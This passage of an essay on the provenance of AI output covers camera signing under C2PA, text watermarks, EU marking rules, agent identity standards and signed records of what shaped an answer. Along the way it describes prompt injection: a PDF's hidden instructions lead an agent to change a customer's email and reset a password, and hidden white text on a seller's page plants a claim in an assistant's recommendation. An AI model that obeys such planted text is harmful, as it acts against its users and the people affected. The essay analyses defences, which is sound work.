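On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photos under the C2PA standard. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes a way around it that the photographer Adam Horshack found within about a week. Horshack owned two of the cameras and had turned signing on in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic he had made in Photoshop, then moved the memory card to the signing camera. Its multiple-exposure mode lays a new shot over a stored one, and the camera signed the combined picture as its own.

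He later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. Like Hardy's compiler, the camera had legitimate authority, in this case to certify photos, and used it on a file that someone else had supplied.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and told registered users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof of provenance along with Horshack. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools also kept accepting the pictures because, by default, they didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack made a tool run that check, his pictures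 failed. As of September 22, 2025, he had asked the maintainers of one widely used tool to make the check the default.

Revocation would be even more awkward for an assistant's operator. If one certificate covers all of the assistant's answers, revoking it over the accusation against Daniel would discredit millions of answers that nobody had tampered with, and the next hijacked answer would still be signed with the new certificate. The operator would have to withdraw answers one at a time, on a public list for checking tools to consult. The Nikon case suggests that many tools wouldn't consult the list unless their developers were required to make them do so.

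### Watermarks and the European duty to mark AI output

A watermark puts the mark in the content itself. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly prefers one half. Readers notice nothing, but software with the key can count how many tokens came from the preferred half. In unmarked text it should be about half of them. If the watermark raises the share to 60 percent, a text of n tokens will be

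z = (0.6n − 0.5n) ÷ (0.5√n) = 0.2√n

standard deviations above what chance would give. Length therefore matters a great deal. An unmarked text of 50 tokens has about a 10 percent chance of scoring that high by luck. At 200 tokens the chance is about 0.3 percent, and at 1,000 it is less than one in a billion.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video those systems generate. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but a July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply. Separately, organizations that use AI to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose that use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

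*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. The code is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Images, audio and video should have both a watermark and signed metadata attached to the file. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks only C2PA fits the code's description of this metadata. Ordinary text should have only a watermark because, according to the code, it cannot carry metadata. C2PA's invisible characters are supposed to make that possible. Text needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long texts, according to the code. Companies may therefore limit the text detector to experts such as regulators,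 fact-checkers and journalists.

Many of Grok's replies on X are shorter than 150 words, so they may not need a watermark. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2026) also exempt output that "merely reproduces existing content" from marking, along with very short outputs such as single words. The Commission's example of reproduced content is a music playlist, but the same reasoning could well cover the link that Grok copied from an advertiser's video. If an agent repeats an attacker's words unchanged, its output may therefore carry no mark.

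Marta's answer would be long enough and new enough to need a mark. But the detector would give the same result for that answer, for an honest answer about heaters and for an apology written on a dare, since a language model produced all three. Marta already knew she was reading an AI's answer, and in experiments, AI labels haven't done much to reduce people's belief in the labelled content. Where the assistant repeats the heater company's own phrase, the mark could even mislead her slightly by suggesting that no person wrote that phrase.

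These marks are better suited to catching AI output that passes for human work. Even so, a reporter who received DeepSeek's supposed apology to Wang Yibo as a long text file could have used a detector to learn that a chatbot had written it. That would have been a good reason to call the company, although companies also use chatbots to draft real statements.

### Which agent, and acting for whom

Identity matters even more for agents, because websites and other agents have to decide whether to deal with them. A program that visits a shop's website can easily call itself ChatGPT. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on web bot authentication to prevent this. The operator publishes a public key, its agent signs each request, and the shop checks the signature. A delegation credential adds who the agent is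 acting for and what it may do, such as spend up to $100 on Marta's behalf. In early 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and control their access.

Such standards address failures like the one at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In early 2026 the site exposed its agents' secret keys to outsiders. Anyone who copied a key could post under that agent's name, and readers could not have noticed. Credentials that expire within minutes would make a stolen key nearly useless, and an operator that discovers a theft can revoke the key and issue another, which returns control of the name to the real agent.

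A misled agent still has its own key, so replacing the key doesn't stop the attack. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale describes a user asking an agent to summarize a PDF containing hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. Each credential is valid and the record of who delegated authority to whom is complete, but the user asked for neither action. Kale belongs to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that published a framework for agent identity in April 2026. He thinks such frameworks handle identity well, but argues that they establish who is making a request, not whether anyone wanted it.

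Kale's remedy is a signed intent digest. When the user makes a request, ordinary software hashes the request together with the operation it calls for and signs the result. Each tool then compares the operation it is about to perform with the signed one. If the user asked for a PDF summary and the agent tries to change an email address, the operations don't match and the tool refuses. The scheme is weakest where software decides which operation a request calls for. This is easy for a summary, but a user who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" has arguably asked for dozens of operations, and a planted instruction could pass as one of them.

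The digest wouldn't have protected Marta either. She asked for an answer about heaters and the agent gave her one, so the requested operation matched the one performed. It also wouldn't have stopped the stranger who hijacked the insurer's assistant, because he asked for a post and the assistant posted.

European rules may make this kind of mistake more persuasive. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents that deal with people should disclose that they are AI and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The insurer's assistant would name the insurer. That is correct, since the insurer deployed the assistant and intends to be the only one directing it. But a neighbour of Daniel's who reads the disclosure above the accusation will conclude that the insurer endorses the accusation.

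### A record of what shaped the answer

A more helpful record would show what went into an answer as well as what came out. For Marta's heater, it might look like this:

| Entry | What it contains | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A user asked which of three heaters she can leave on in a child's bedroom | Nobody asked for praise of one brand |
| Saved notes | None | No earlier "Summarize with AI" button had planted a preference |
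| Pages read | Three sellers' pages and two review sites, each with a time and a hash | The assistant never looked at the recall list |
| Words copied | "Safest in its class", from white text on a seller's page | The seller supplied the main claim |
| Signature | The operator's | Nobody has changed the record since |

With this record, the parents in the group chat could have discounted the recommendation as they would an advertisement. They wouldn't need the whole table, because one line under the answer, with a note that its main claim came from the manufacturer, would give them most of what they needed. For Grok's apology, the line could have been "A user asked for an apology." The record would help less with a planted forum post, because it would lead to a stranger with an invented name. For an altered photo, it would have to include the model's own description of the picture, so that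 a reader could compare the two.

Copied words are easy to find, since ordinary software can search the pages for runs of words that also appear in the answer. Paraphrases are harder. The operator could rerun the question with one page left out and see how often the recommendation changes:

influence of a page = (share of runs that recommend the heater with all pages) − (share that recommend it without that page)

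If the share falls from 90 percent to 20 percent without the seller's page, that page accounts for 70 points. But with five pages and ten runs for each version, the operator would have to run the model 60 times to explain one answer. The method can also fail if the company has planted its claim on two pages, because leaving out either one may change nothing. It seems better suited to investigating complaints than to explaining everyday answers.

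The record would take little space if it held only addresses, hashes and short quotations. At two kilobytes per answer, a service that gives a billion answers a day would store two terabytes a day, a small amount for a company of that size. But a hash can show only that a page has changed, not what it said before, and the heater company would surely delete its white paragraph once people started asking. Keeping copies of the pages, at perhaps 100 kilobytes per answer, would take 50 times as much space and mean storing a great deal of other people's writing.

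Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Marta's question reveals that she has a child, and other people ask about illnesses and divorces. The operator could publish only a hash of the question combined with a random number, so that nobody could test guesses against it, and disclose the question if a dispute arose. But somebody has to decide when to disclose it, and if the user decides, an attacker who coaxed an apology out of a chatbot will keep the question secret. As a compromise, the operator could disclose only the kind of request, such as "text written to a user's instructions". A model would probably have to classify the requests, and leading questions would be hard to classify.

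Regulators have mostly avoided requiring such records. Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional and restrict it to outputs, and they say that the measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts. Even the metadata they do require has raised privacy concerns. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, complained that an earlier draft had no privacy safeguards for signed metadata, although what counts as personal data there is contested. The final code encourages companies to add details such as the names of the AI system and its supplier and the time of creation, but no privacy-sensitive information. These details would not have shown Marta where the claim came from.

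The C2PA standard comes closer because its credentials can list "ingredients", the materials that went into a file. One type of ingredient is an input, such as the prompt given to an AI system. In principle an assistant could list Marta's question and all five web pages this way, but the standard doesn't require it. Software also checks an ingredient's own credentials only when adding it. Later viewers usually don't have the original material, so they have to trust the signer's description of it.

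An operator can falsify its record even with perfect cryptography, because it writes the record itself. It could leave out an embarrassing system prompt, and the signature would still be valid. Outside auditors could compare a sample of records with the operator's internal logs. The record also has to come from the software that fetches the pages. If the model wrote it, the white paragraph could include an instruction to leave the seller's page off the list.

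Companies could start by signing the statements they do mean. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, an extension to C2PA, lets a named person or organization add its own signature to a credential, separate from that of the software that made the file. A press office could sign every official statement with a credential that no chatbot can use. Reporters who saw an apology from @grok without that signature would then have had reason to treat it as the bot's output. This would need no record of prompts, but it works only if the company signs its statements consistently and reporters routinely check for the signature.
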